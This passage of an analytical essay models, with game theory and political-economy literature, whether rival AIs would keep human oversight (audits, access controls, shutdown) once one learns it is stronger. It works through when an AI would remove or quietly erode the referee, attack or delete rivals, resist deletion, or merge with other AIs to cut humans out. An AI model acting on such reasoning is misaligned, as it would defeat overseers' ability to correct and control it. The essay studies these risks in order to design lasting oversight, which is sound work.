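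New terms could still hold for a while if the AIs are risk-averse. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of the units it gets. An AI with an 80% chance of winning would then want at least 57.6 units not to fight, and its rival would accept anything above 3.6. Humans could keep their 20 units and divide the other 80 into 58 and 22, and both AIs would prefer that to fighting. If the stronger AI's chance of winning is p, it needs 90p² units and the weaker AI needs 90(1 − p)². These add up to less than 80 until p reaches about 94%. Beyond that, no division works unless humans keep less than 20 units, and they must keep fewer than 10 if the stronger AI is certain to win.

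So a square-root AI that rejects equal shares at 67% might accept some kind of referee until it is 94% sure. But with each change, the referee protects the weaker AI less. *Constitutional Contract* describes an extreme case, in which people are very unequal. The strong could eliminate the weak, or agree to let them work and keep slightly more than they need to survive, which Buchanan compares to a contract of slavery. Under a deal like that, humans might still be the enforcers, but they would be enforcing the strongest AI's terms.

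### A referee that is already in place

The best reply is that an AI does not have to want the referee later if it cannot easily remove it. While their ranks are uncertain, the AIs might accept access controls, audits and shutdown arrangements that the strongest would never agree to once ranks are known. Brennan and Buchanan name "identifiable self-interest" as an obstacle to constitutional reform. Early on, the AIs cannot identify theirs, and the controls would already be in place by the time they could.

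Buchanan's *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* gives this reply some support, arguing that a government that is determined enough can maintain almost any set of rights, including one that no new bargain would produce. An AI certain of being the stronger gains 50 units by removing the referee, so it would leave the referee in place if it had to give up more than 50 units to remove it.

The attempt might also fail and leave the AI with nothing. With that risk, the AI faces the same choice as before, between a certain 40 units and a chance at 90, but the chance now depends on beating the humans instead of its rival. The square-root AI rebels only if it thinks its chance of success is above two-thirds, and the linear AI only if it thinks its chance is above 44%. A 2% risk of failure is enough to deter the AI with modest wants. An AI that is still slightly unsure of its rank has to beat both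 the humans and its rival. If it is 90% sure that it is stronger than its rival and thinks it has a 70% chance against the humans, its overall chance is 63%, which is too low for the square-root AI to rebel.

These figures help only if human power keeps up with the strongest AI. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power and cannot replace power. He describes hunter-gatherers who share food fairly equally but secretly hoard it when they think they can get away with it. They mostly comply because the others would punish them, and if the group thinks a man has more than his fair share, he cannot stop someone from taking some of it. Even the best hunter is weaker than everyone else together, but that might not be true of an AI that pulled far enough ahead.

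Humans also have to remain willing to enforce the rules. Buchanan warns that an enforcing agent may become more reluctant to act as the gap grows between the rights it protects and people's actual strengths. The strongest AI would probably also be the most useful, which would give its human overseers another reason not to enforce the rules against it.

An AI might also never need to confront the referee. Econlib's *Can a Constitution Limit the State* reports the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay's objection that a decisive coalition will get its way under any constitution, if only by reinterpreting it. An AI could leave every rule in place while narrowing what auditors were allowed to inspect or taking over the work they relied on. If it lost little at each step, it might never lose the 50 units that were supposed to deter it.

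The referee also has to become hard to remove before any AI is confident enough to try. In the two-AI model, one good test result may give a square-root AI that confidence.

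## The case that the agreement outlasts the uncertainty

An AI that knows it is the strongest today may not know how long that will last. If it expects a rival to overtake it, it has a selfish reason to keep the referee, even though it would do better without one for now. It might also keep the referee because it committed to do so before it knew its rank. Either reason could be enough on its own.

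### A leader that expects to be overtaken

Economists have studied turnover in power mostly among political parties. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (1998), in *A Theory of Political Compromise*, imagine two parties and a fixed pie, which the party in power can divide however it likes in every period. Power shifts between the parties at random, with odds that depend on their present strength. Nobody enforces a fair split, but the governing party leaves something for the opposition because it expects to be in opposition itself one day and wants the same treatment.

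Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, add production. Several groups work, and the group in power divides everything they have produced. In the best arrangements, each group's work and consumption stay the same from period to period, whoever rules. If the ruling group takes everything instead, the others stop working, and from then on whoever rules must live on its own output. They prove that some of these best arrangements can survive if the groups care enough about the future, and that fewer survive the more likely the ruling group is to stay in power.

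A ruling group gains more from breaking the agreement if it is likely to stay in power. A group that complies gets the same amount in and out of power, so it does not care how often power changes hands, but a group that seizes everything profits only while it rules. This contradicts a common view, which the paper traces to the economist Mancur Olson, that a secure ruler governs better than a "roving bandit" because it will be around to enjoy the results.

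In both models, the parties restrain themselves without an outside referee. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, comes closer to the AIs' situation by asking why politicians in power would put up with an independent court. He argues that risk-averse parties in ongoing competition can use the court to enforce restraint on each other, accepting limits while they govern in return for protection when they are out of power.

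### The two-AI model over time

The two-AI model can be extended in the same way, although none of these papers is about AI. Suppose the AIs contest 100 units every year and both know which of them is ahead. With a referee, each gets 40 units a year. Without one, they fight every year and the leader takes 90. The leader is still ahead the next year with probability q, its *persistence of rank*. If the leader ever defies the referee, both AIs lose it permanently.

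Both AIs value the square root of their units, and they care less about later years. Each year counts d times as much as the year before it, where d is a number below 1 called the *discount factor*. (In the single contest, d stood for the units that a fight destroyed.)

Let L be the total value of a future without a referee to the AI that is ahead, and W its value to the AI that is behind. The leader gets √90 this year. Next year it is still ahead with probability q and behind with probability 1 − q. The weaker AI gets nothing this year and has the opposite chances:

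L = √90 + d[qL + (1 − q)W]

W = d[(1 − q)L + qW]

Adding the two equations gives L + W = √90 / (1 − d), and subtracting them gives L − W = √90 / (1 − d(2q − 1)). L is half the sum of these two results:

L = ½√90 × [1 / (1 − d) + 1 / (1 − d(2q − 1))]

Keeping the referee gives the leader √40 every year, which is worth √40 / (1 − d) in total. The leader keeps the referee if this is at least L. Since √40 is two thirds of √90, the comparison simplifies in three steps:

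1. 1 / (3(1 − d)) ≥ 1 / (1 − d(2q − 1))
2. 1 − d(2q − 1) ≥ 3(1 − d)
3. q ≤ 2 − 1/d

So at d = 0.9, the leader keeps the referee only if its chance of losing the lead each year is at least 11%, meaning its persistence is at most 89%.

| Discount factor d | Highest persistence at which the leader keeps the referee | Lowest yearly chance of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 25% |
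| 0.9 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 1% |

A leader at the limit expects to be ahead for two thirds of its future, counting later years for less. This is equivalent to the earlier break-even confidence of two thirds, at which a square-root AI left the referee in the single contest. The weaker AI always wants to keep the referee, because it expects to be ahead for less than half of its future, again counting later years for less.

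Whether an AI stays in the agreement still depends heavily on what it values. A linear AI would leave however persistent its lead was. Even if the lead changed hands every year, the current leader would be ahead for more than half of its discounted future, which is above the linear AI's break-even point of 44%. The AI with modest wants, whose break-even confidence was about 98%, would stay at d = 0.9 if it faced even a 0.2% chance each year of losing the lead.

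The agreement also depends on an AI's patience, which may be low. If an AI cares only about its own actions and expects a 40% chance of retirement each year, its annual discount factor is at most 0.6. Training an AI to be more risk-averse could also make it less patient, as it did in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. Greater risk aversion raises the maximum persistence at which an AI would keep the referee, but greater impatience lowers it.

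*Distributional Disputes and Civil Conflict* (Herschel Grossman, 2003) lists similar conditions for a constitution that two social classes will obey without an outside enforcer. Neither class should have a big advantage in a civil conflict, fighting should cost a lot compared with what the winner could take, and both classes should care greatly about the future. In the two-AI model, the fight costs only 10 units and the leader is certain to win, so whether a risk-averse AI keeps the agreement depends mostly on how much it cares about the future.

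### What happens to an AI that falls behind

The result also depends on the overtaken AI getting its 40 units. In Acemoglu and colleagues' reply to Olson, a ruling group has reason to behave well because others can still reward it after it leaves power. But a human company might switch off a model that a better one has overtaken. If the leader expects to get nothing after losing its lead, with or without a referee, only its years in the lead matter to its choice. It gets 90 units in each of those years without the referee and 40 with it, so it would leave the agreement no matter how soon it expected to fall behind.

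Humans who wanted the leader's support would therefore have to look after AIs that were no longer useful, or at least let them keep what they had earned. The share-price AI from the opening example might need less, because its maker's shares can keep rising without it, but the AI that wants more copies of itself would need its copies to keep running.

Humans would also have to wait a long time before restoring the referee after a rebellion. The condition above assumes that they never restore it. If they restored it a year after every rebellion, the leader could take 90 units whenever it was ahead and go back to 40 afterwards. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.8, they would have to wait about nine years for rebellion to leave the leader worse off. But humans would suffer in those years too, and would probably want to restore the referee much sooner.

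A leader whose persistence is slightly too high might stay in the agreement if it got a larger share. Suppose the leader gets 71 of the AIs' 80 units and its rival gets 9, and they swap shares whenever the lead changes. At d = 0.9, a leader with square-root utility would then keep the referee up to a persistence of about 94%.

The political models also give more to parties strong enough to demand it, and these gains can last. *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), the published version of Dixit and colleagues' paper, reports that a governing party's share depends partly on whether it was stronger earlier in the same spell in power. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a group that must be given a better deal to keep it from taking everything also gets more weight in later divisions.

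Among AIs, however, a larger share might weaken the leader's loyalty instead of securing it. The units stand for chips, energy and money, all of which can make an AI more capable. A leader that received 71 units a year would be harder to overtake than one that received 40, so the larger share would raise q and give the leader less reason to be loyal.

### If the lead can become permanent

The main objection to the turnover argument is that the leader may be able to stop the turnover. If it can make its lead permanent, q is 1, and the condition requires d to be at least 1. A leader that discounts the future at all would then drop the referee, because it would get 90 units a year forever instead of 40.

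In the condition, q affects only what the leader expects after a rebellion, because under the referee it gets 40 units whether or not it stays ahead. So q depends on how long the lead would last once no referee restrained the leader. Past changes of lead among AI developers are weak evidence of that, because the models in front were not free to delete their competitors.

An AI that had thrown off the referee could delete its rival, take the rival's chips and prevent anyone from training a new rival. With d = 0.9 and q = 0.8 again, keeping the referee is worth 63.2 to the leader. Rebelling is worth 57.7 if the lead keeps changing hands as before, and 94.9 if the lead becomes permanent. A 15% chance that rebellion would make the lead permanent is therefore enough to make the leader rebel.

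Acemoglu and colleagues treat changes of power as random events that no group can influence, and leave their causes to future research. This assumption fits parties that keep competing in elections after a defeat better than it fits AIs that can delete each other.

They find, however, that groups would want turnover to continue if they could choose before knowing who would rule. In a numerical example with two groups, both prefer a 60% chance that the ruling group keeps power to a 90% chance, as long as neither knows which will rule first. Once one group is in power, the change to 60% may no longer benefit both, and the paper does not predict that societies will drift towards more frequent turnover by themselves.

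The same reasoning suggests that a human referee could also limit how much computing power the leading AI receives, or make sure that its rivals can still train successors. AIs that did not know how they would rank might accept such rules, which would later help keep the leader loyal to the agreement. The rules would have to take effect before one AI was far enough ahead to block them.

### Attacking before the decline

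A leader that expects to be overtaken might also attack while it still can. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* why states do this even when both sides know each other's strength and would be better off with a settlement. In his model, two sides divide a pie in every period, and either can fight at any time. Fighting destroys part of every later pie, but the winner gets all that remains from then on.

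A side that is gaining power has to offer its declining rival enough to prevent an attack today. It can give up everything the two sides are dividing now and promise a share of what they will divide later. But it can't credibly promise more than it would still be willing to give once it is stronger, because it would break the promise. The declining side therefore fights when the shift in power is larger than the losses that peace would avoid.

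In Powell's simplest case, both sides are very patient and value each unit equally. If a fight destroys a tenth of everything, as in the two-AI model, the declining side attacks when it expects its chance of winning to drop by more than about 11 percentage points. (The match with the 11% above is a coincidence.) Risk-averse AIs would accept a larger drop before attacking.

An advantage from striking first has a similar effect, since an AI that waits gives its rival the chance to strike. If moving first raised each side's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and being attacked lowered it by as much, no peaceful division would be safe. Powell also considers bargaining over things that are a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Small concessions of such things need not lead to war, but a concession that suddenly shifts the balance of power can. Chips could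 pose this risk for AIs if some amount of computing power allowed a jump in capability.

The prospect of decline can make a leader keep the agreement or attack, depending on whether a victory would be final. In the model of two AIs over time, the loser survives and may be ahead next year, so the leader wants protection. In Powell's model, one victory is permanent, so the leader wants to fight while it is still ahead. The AIs may be closer to Powell's case because software is easy to delete.

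A good referee would remove the leader's reason to attack. In Powell's argument, states fight because nobody can hold the rising side to its promises, which is the referee's job. But the leader would have to trust the referee to restrain the AI that overtakes it, and that AI will probably be more capable than the leader is now. If the leader doubts that humans will manage this, it will expect the other AI to take what it has once it falls behind, and it will again have a reason to attack before then.

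Other work on war suggests ways to keep a shift in power from ending in an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, shows that with complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over what makes them powerful, for example by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning an armament programme. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises a paper in which he and Alexandre Debs argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment. They argue that peace prevails if rivals can see that investment clearly, because a state will not begin a build-up that it knows would provoke an attack.

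AIs could use similar agreements to limit the size of training runs and open them to inspection. But companies currently decide when to train a stronger model, so an AI cannot promise its rival that its maker will hold back. If human auditors and regulators could find secret training runs, they could make such a limit credible, and the leading AI would have another reason to keep them in place.

### Paying after the coin has landed

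In the argument so far, the leader keeps the referee only because it expects to gain from it later. An AI that honours earlier commitments might keep the referee even if it expected to gain nothing. Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* explains the idea with a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. God, whose predictions are always right, flips a coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $5. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid the $5 after heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks you for the $5.

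Alexander writes that most people do not want to pay, because the world in which they would have won the million did not happen. But before the flip, being someone who would pay is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5, or $499,997.50 on average. Anyone designing an AI to do well in such situations would therefore want it to pay. An *updateless agent* would pay, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its situation, even when doing so now leaves it worse off.

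An AI's rank can take the place of the coin. Before learning its rank, a square-root AI prefers the referee to the fight, so its best policy is to keep the referee whether it turns out to be stronger or weaker. If it then learns that it is the stronger, it gives up 50 units by keeping the referee. An ordinary AI would drop the referee at that point, as most people would refuse when God asks for $5, but an updateless AI would keep it for the same reason that it would pay the $5.

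Alexander applies the puzzle to wealth before applying it to superintelligences. A poor person tells a rich one that, before either knew who would be rich, he resolved to give the other money if he turned out to be the rich one and the other would have done the same for him. Someone who would pay God might also pay the poor person. Alexander admits that he passes over whether the poor person can really predict what the rich one would have done, and whether he made his resolution before he knew he was poor.

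His short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* presents the idea as a bargain. A new superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up in a universe nearly 13 billion years old. It reasons that it is unlikely to be the first of its kind and that any older superintelligence will be strong enough to destroy it. So it simulates an older one and tries to negotiate its own surrender, threatening to ruin as much of space as it can if it isn't given fair terms.

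The simulated elder replies that it was afraid too when it first woke up, because it also thought it was probably not the oldest. Both would therefore have wanted the same deal at the start, in which the stronger protects the weaker unless this is too inconvenient. They could combine their goals or leave the weaker its own star system. For each, the deal turns an even chance of annihilation into near-certain survival, in return for giving the other some help.

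The bargain combines insurance with threats. 9-tsiak threatens to use its weapons, and the elder says it will destroy any superintelligence that has not promised to spare civilisations that might produce others. Without these threats, only the commitment would stop a superintelligence that found itself strongest from ignoring the deal. A commenter called Loquat doubted that the commitment would be enough, asking how an AI could guarantee that its future self would make a sacrifice that helped only its competitors.

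### Whether AIs could rely on such commitments

An updateless AI keeps to whichever policy was best before it knew its rank, so it supports a referee only if it would have supported one under uncertainty. The linear AI's best policy was to fight, so being updateless does not lead it to want a referee.

How far back the AI looks also matters. If a square-root AI chose its policy when it was already 70% sure of being the stronger, its best policy was to fight, because 70% is above its break-even confidence. AIs built by companies with very different amounts of computing power may never have thought their chances were even. An AI that reasons in the ordinary way until it learns that it is ahead has no selfish reason to become updateless about its rank at that point, so the commitment has to come earlier, from the AI itself or from its training.

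Alexander argues that a designer would want an AI that keeps its side of a bargain, but does not argue that present training produces one. A designer with rivals might also hesitate, because an AI that honours unspoken bargains with other AIs is harder to predict and control, and some of those bargains might be against human interests.

Prediction is the other difficulty. The policy pays only if a stronger rival would spare the AI because it predicts that the AI would have done the same. Suppose the rival's predictions are right with probability r. If a square-root AI adopts the policy of keeping the referee, it gets √40 when it is the stronger and, with probability r, √40 when it is the weaker. If it adopts the policy of fighting, it gets √90 when it is the stronger and √40 when it is the weaker and the rival wrongly expects it to cooperate:

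Keep: ½√40 + ½r√40

Fight: ½√90 + ½(1 − r)√40

If an AI has even odds of being the stronger one, keeping the referee is the better policy when r is at least 75%. The condition is much easier to meet in God's puzzle, where $5 is at stake against $1,000,000 and God's predictions would need to be only slightly better than a coin toss.

It is unclear whether AIs could reach 75%. Alexander's examples use perfect copies of the other party's mind, but rival companies keep their models secret from each other. The weaker AI depends on the stronger one's restraint, but is also likely to be the worse predictor. If it can't tell whether the stronger AI would keep its word, it may prepare to fight, or help humans build controls that don't rely on promises.

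If the AIs can predict each other well and bind themselves, they may not need humans, because they could keep to an even split of all 100 units. A square-root AI would adopt this policy if its rival's predictions were right at least 67% of the time, whereas committing to the referee requires 75%. Even the linear AI would adopt the even split if its rival's predictions were right 90% of the time. In the model, any accuracy high enough for commitment to sustain the human referee is therefore also high enough to sustain a deal that leaves humans out.

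Research on politics has found a similar trade-off between norms and formal constraints. Collegio Carlo Alberto's *Giovanna Invernizzi publishes in the American Journal of Political Science* describes a model by Invernizzi and Michael Ting in which, when norms are strong, cooperation is easier with fewer checks and balances. According to *The dynamics of political compromise*, supermajority rules, which are meant to restrain the party in power, can also reduce compromise.

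Humans could still be useful if AIs could not predict each other's behavior well enough alone. Auditors with access to both models might test how each would behave if it were ahead and report the results to the other. If that raised the accuracy of the AIs' predictions from 60% to 80%, a square-root AI would choose the referee over fighting, and the AIs could not reach a private deal without the auditors. But an AI that later learned to predict its rivals without human help would have less reason to keep the auditors.

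## The case that AIs would protect one another without humans

An AI that fears ending up weakest wants protection, which its rivals could provide instead of humans if they had some way to make an agreement binding. In the two-AI model, the AIs would then keep the 20 units that otherwise go to humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs would find a way to protect one another without humans. They are responding to the hope that AIs will need property law among themselves and that the same law will keep humans safe. They doubt that several AIs of similar ability will exist, since one might use an early breakthrough to take control of the world, though they call this hard to predict. Another page of the supplement, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, compares the situation to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out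 if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones but grows if each produces 1.02. A small difference between two AIs could likewise lead to a large gap in ability.

If several AIs do coexist, Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have ways of trusting one another that humans lack. They might inspect each other's minds for plans to steal. If that proved hard, they might redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs might also jointly oversee building a third to represent them both, or fuse their minds. Humans could not propose a trustworthy design of their own, and could not tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them. Robbing humans would not make other AIs distrust the robber, just as a farmer's neighbours don't expect him to rob them because he takes eggs from his hens.

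Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from leverage, using the example of a new city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and require the human residents to obey. They predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the real power, although nobody could say when or how. Humans refereeing far more capable AIs would be in the position of the mice. But if an AI has to choose a side while humans still run the data centres, humans will not yet have lost control.

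### The values handshake

Scott Alexander describes one way for AIs to merge, the *values handshake*, in *The Hour I First Believed*. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they could rewrite themselves as a single successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

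If the two AIs went to war, they would use up resources on weapons, the winner might be left too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might destroy everything within reach. They could avoid all this by splitting the universe in half, but Alexander thinks merging into a single successor is better. The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited best, without trading, and no outsider could exploit a rivalry between the two.

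In the two-AI model, merging at 60–40 odds gives the AIs 60 and 40 units, while fighting gives them 54 and 36 on average. Both AIs gain from merging at any odds short of certainty, because it saves the 10 units that a fight would destroy. An AI that learns it is the stronger one may therefore still want to merge, even after it stops wanting a human referee.

But the terms get worse for the weaker AI as the ranks become clearer. At odds of 95 to 5 it receives 5 units, which is close to the outcome it wanted insurance against. The table shows how much an AI with square-root utility would value the prospect of a later handshake before it knew whether it would be the stronger or the weaker one. For comparison, a lasting human referee is worth 6.32 to it.

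| Odds once the ranks are known | Units for the stronger and the weaker AI | Value before the ranks are known |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50 and 50 | 7.07 |
| 60–40 | 60 and 40 | 7.04 |
| 80–20 | 80 and 20 | 6.71 |
| 90–10 | 90 and 10 | 6.32 |
| 95–5 | 95 and 5 | 5.99 |
| 100–0 | 100 and 0 | 5.00 |

The AIs would rather wait and merge later than accept the human referee if they expect their relative capability to stay closer than 90 to 10, but they would prefer the referee if they expect a wider gap. An immediate merger on even terms would be better than either option. So would a later merger if the AIs were updateless and gave the weaker party an equal share.

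The engineer Wei Dai suggested a similar merger a decade earlier, in *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008). Two companies that cooperate by trading have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but requires monitoring the people who run the merged firm. Dai argued that two AIs could avoid that monitoring by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI once, while building it, which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

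The parties would have to be careful about whether they agreed to a weighted average of their goals or a 60–40 mix of products, because the two can produce different results. If paperclips and thumbtacks use the same hardware and each AI values every unit of its product equally, a successor that gives paperclips a weight of 60 and thumbtacks 40 will make only paperclips, because each unit of hardware adds more to the weighted total that way. If each AI instead values its product by the square root of the quantity made, the same weights lead to a split of about 69 to 31.

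### What the private deal may cost

An even split without humans gives each AI 50 units, compared with 40 under the human referee. If setting up this private split uses s units, each AI gets (100 − s)/2, so the AIs do better with the referee only if s is more than 20. Risk aversion does not change this threshold, because both arrangements give each AI a guaranteed amount. The linear AI would rather fight than accept the referee, but it would agree to a private split that takes less than 10 units to set up.

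If the referee itself poses any danger, AIs would give up more to avoid it. For example, if humans had a one in ten chance of leaving an AI with nothing, perhaps by shutting it down, a square-root AI would prefer a private deal that used up as much as about 35 units.

A human referee is less attractive relative to a private deal if the AIs contest 100 units every year, because humans take their 20 units each time, while setting up the deal uses units only once. Suppose each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Even if setting up the deal used all 100 units of the first year, a square-root AI would value the deal at 63.6 and the referee at 63.2.

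If humans kept 5 units a year instead of 20, the AIs would save much less by leaving them out. But the AIs would still do at least as well with a private deal that used almost no resources and worked perfectly. The case for a human referee therefore depends on the private deal being unavailable or unreliable, or on humans offering something the AIs cannot provide for themselves.

### Whether AIs can inspect one another in time

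Nobody has publicly shown a reliable way to read a model's goals from its inner workings, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe what much more capable AIs might do. The AIs in the opening example have to choose within a year. If they can't verify each other by then, they still have to choose between the referee and the fight.

Imperfect inspection might be enough for the AIs to do without a human referee. If the AIs would fight whenever a private split failed, an AI with square-root utility would still prefer that split to the referee as long as the split had more than about a 68% chance of holding.

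A misaligned AI would have difficulty letting a rival examine its mind, because it would need its developer's permission or a way around its developer's security. Making itself easier for rivals to read would probably also make it easier for its developer to read, and the developer might then discover the misalignment. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI companies have strong incentives to switch off or retrain even a moderately misaligned system.

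Human control could also directly hinder a merger. The forum post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets humans shut down or change it and its successors seemingly could not merge with an AI that does not. The post treats this as a drawback of such controls, since AIs that can merge may outcompete those that cannot. But it is an advantage for a human referee as long as every leading AI remains under such control.

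An AI that supports an external referee only because it has no alternative may not support it for long. If it expects to be able to inspect its rivals in three years, it needs a referee only until then, and would want one that is easy to remove afterwards. It might back audits and court orders but oppose any control built into the hardware.

### Who would control the joint AI

A jointly built AI ends the rivalry only if neither of the AIs building it has secretly shaped it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans could not spot a design that would cheat them. The same might be true of the weaker of two AIs, and neither AI knows yet whether it will be the weaker. The stronger AI might hide a flaw in the design and end up with all 100 units. If the chance of that were above about 36%, an AI whose utility is the square root of its units, with even odds of being the stronger or the weaker, would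 prefer the human referee.

The mistake would also be hard to undo, because once the parents have handed over their chips and money, they have no means left to resist what they built. They could remove the temptation to withhold assets by programming the new AI to act only for the parent that contributed if the other held back, but this would not protect either parent from a flaw they had both missed.

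Dai noticed a related difficulty for minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could all adopt a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. As groups combined, fewer outsiders would remain, and once only two groups were left, no outside AI would be left to do the checking. Humans might be able to do it by certifying which program was running on which machines, at least while they controlled the machines. But the AIs would need humans only during the changeover and would owe them nothing afterward.

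### Institutions that already exist

Human courts, police forces and data-centre controls are already running, so an AI that wants protection from them does not have to design anything or persuade a rival to submit to an inspection. Robin Hanson's *Prefer law to values* relies on AIs following the same law among themselves as they do with people. Two other posts on his blog explain how humans might encourage this. *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* recommends letting uploads (software copies of human minds) lend and sell to each other through the institutions they use with ordinary humans. *Seek Peace, Not Values* recommends that robots and people live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both.

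*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies to Hanson that if AIs can merge their goals, they have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the laws they share with humans. It adds that trying to preserve those shared laws for the AI era would probably be futile.

The disagreement is partly about timing again, but also about how many AIs there are. Existing law has an advantage because everyone already expects everyone else to follow it. Two AIs could agree between themselves to switch to a new system. A thousand AIs with contracts, accounts and debts under human law would all have to switch at about the same time, and any that moved early would lose the old protection before the new one worked.

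Hanson's side also has to explain why AIs that kept the law would keep using it to protect humans. *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* concedes that everyone else could always agree to exterminate or enslave some small group, and gives the example of retirees, whom we could treat this way today but don't. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, the protection lasts while a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to enforcing the law. Humans would hold a shrinking share of that power. The AIs could then keep courts, contracts and even the old statutes, and leave out only the human judges and the 20 units.

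### A referee without a favourite

Humans have no obvious reason to care whether an AI that wants copies of itself beats one that wants a higher share price. Each AI would have reason to distrust a referee that its rival had built or helped to train, and a third AI with its own goals might use the role to take everything. As long as humans can still restrain the strongest AI, their weakness could even be reassuring, because a weak referee is less able to take all the AIs' resources.

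Real humans are less neutral than this. The company that built the share-price AI owns shares, and a government may prefer the AI that its own firms and army use. Humans in general would also favour whichever AI did them less harm. Even a human judge with no preference between the two AIs would side with humans against both.

### What human law could offer AIs

The AIs would have more reason to accept human law if it gave them something a private deal could not. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Their model begins without those rights, and humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. If both ignore, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both end up with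 1,000.

"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that a contract not to attack would not help, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. A bare right not to be switched off would not help either, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable, and honouring it would make AIs better off only at human expense. Small contracts, however, would benefit both sides, such as when humans supply computing power in return for medical research. After enough of these exchanges, the expected value of future trade could exceed what either side would win by attacking. Peace would then be stable if each side expected it from the other, but mutual attack would also remain stable. The paper suggests that legal rights could signal which of the two humans intend.

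Their game has two players, humans and AIs. It gives a reason for AIs as a group to leave humans alone, but does not cover whether one AI would want human protection against another. Extending it to that case is a separate step, though not a large one, since an AI with these rights could presumably also sue a rival that robbed it.

In the two-AI model, the AIs would prefer trade under human law to a private split that took no resources to set up only if the trade brought them more than 20 extra units. Salib and Goldstein think such trade could continue even after AIs surpass humans at every task, because an AI whose time is very valuable gains by leaving less valuable jobs to people. They accept that it would end for an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself, or one with no use for human work. And if a merged AI could make the same trades, they would give the original AIs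 no reason to stay with the referee instead of merging.

Property rights would matter most to an AI that had fallen behind, because even perfect enforcement of today's law would let its developer delete it. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computing power it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AIs an incentive to cooperate, and adds that humans could take an AI offline for a while without permanently harming it. An AI that mainly feared deletion would therefore much prefer a referee that might pause it to a rival that might delete it.

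Salib and Goldstein attach duties to these rights. AIs might have to log how they use computing power, give regulators copies of their weights and get human oversight before improving themselves. The last duty would make it harder for one AI to get far ahead of the rest. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs broad privacy, partly because opponents who misjudge each other's strength find it harder to compromise. Among rival AIs, however, this openness could end the uncertainty about rank that made them want a referee. Regulators could preserve some of that uncertainty by not sharing what they learn about each AI with the others.

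### How many parties there are

All of this assumes that different AIs want different things, but copies of one model might not. Yudkowsky and Soares count any number of instances as a single AI if they work toward the same end. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that if millions of copies have identical goals and can coordinate, their actions are best described as those of one decision-maker. A copy that only wants the universe to contain more paperclips doesn't mind if another copy becomes the strongest, so it needs no insurance against that.

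Shared goals therefore reduce the demand for a referee. In the earlier model with ten separate rivals, humans could keep up to 91 of the 100 units before a square-root AI refused. If those ten AIs are five copies each of two models, there are only two parties, and the figure drops to 55. If all ten are copies of one model, none of them wants a referee. A private deal may also be easier with fewer parties. If every AI wanted to inspect every other, ten AIs would have 45 pairs to cover, while two would have one. But if the ten parties jointly built an AI, they would need only ten checks of a single design.

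Identical weights do not guarantee identical goals, however. If an AI's goal is to keep itself running, its copy's goal is to keep a different system running, and the two could compete for the same chips. Retraining can make their goals differ even more, and only one of the old version and its replacement gets the hardware. The first AI in the opening example, whose goal is to have as many copies of itself as possible, would have to decide whether a retrained successor still counts as a copy.

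A human referee would also have trouble telling the AIs apart. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, notes that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that what looks like one agent is often several instances of several models. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves without oversight, because an AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer need to trade with humans. This limit would also help a referee identify which AI had broken a rule, but it would most restrict the AI whose only goal is to make more copies.

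## What people choose before and after they learn their place

In the two-AI model, an AI with square-root utility opposes the referee once it is more than two-thirds sure of being the stronger. This result depends on assumptions about what the AI wants, and most of the evidence on whether real agents switch sides like this comes from people. Experimenters have paid volunteers to choose rules with and without knowing their own position, and political scientists have studied when governing parties tolerate independent courts. The most useful studies ask the same people to choose before and after they learn their position, but few studies do this.

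### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, and a larger harvest meant a larger bonus. The four fields ranged from very poor to very rich. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would also harvest, either helping whoever had the worst fields or collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best ones. Participants learned which field was theirs after choosing in half the design and before choosing in the other half.

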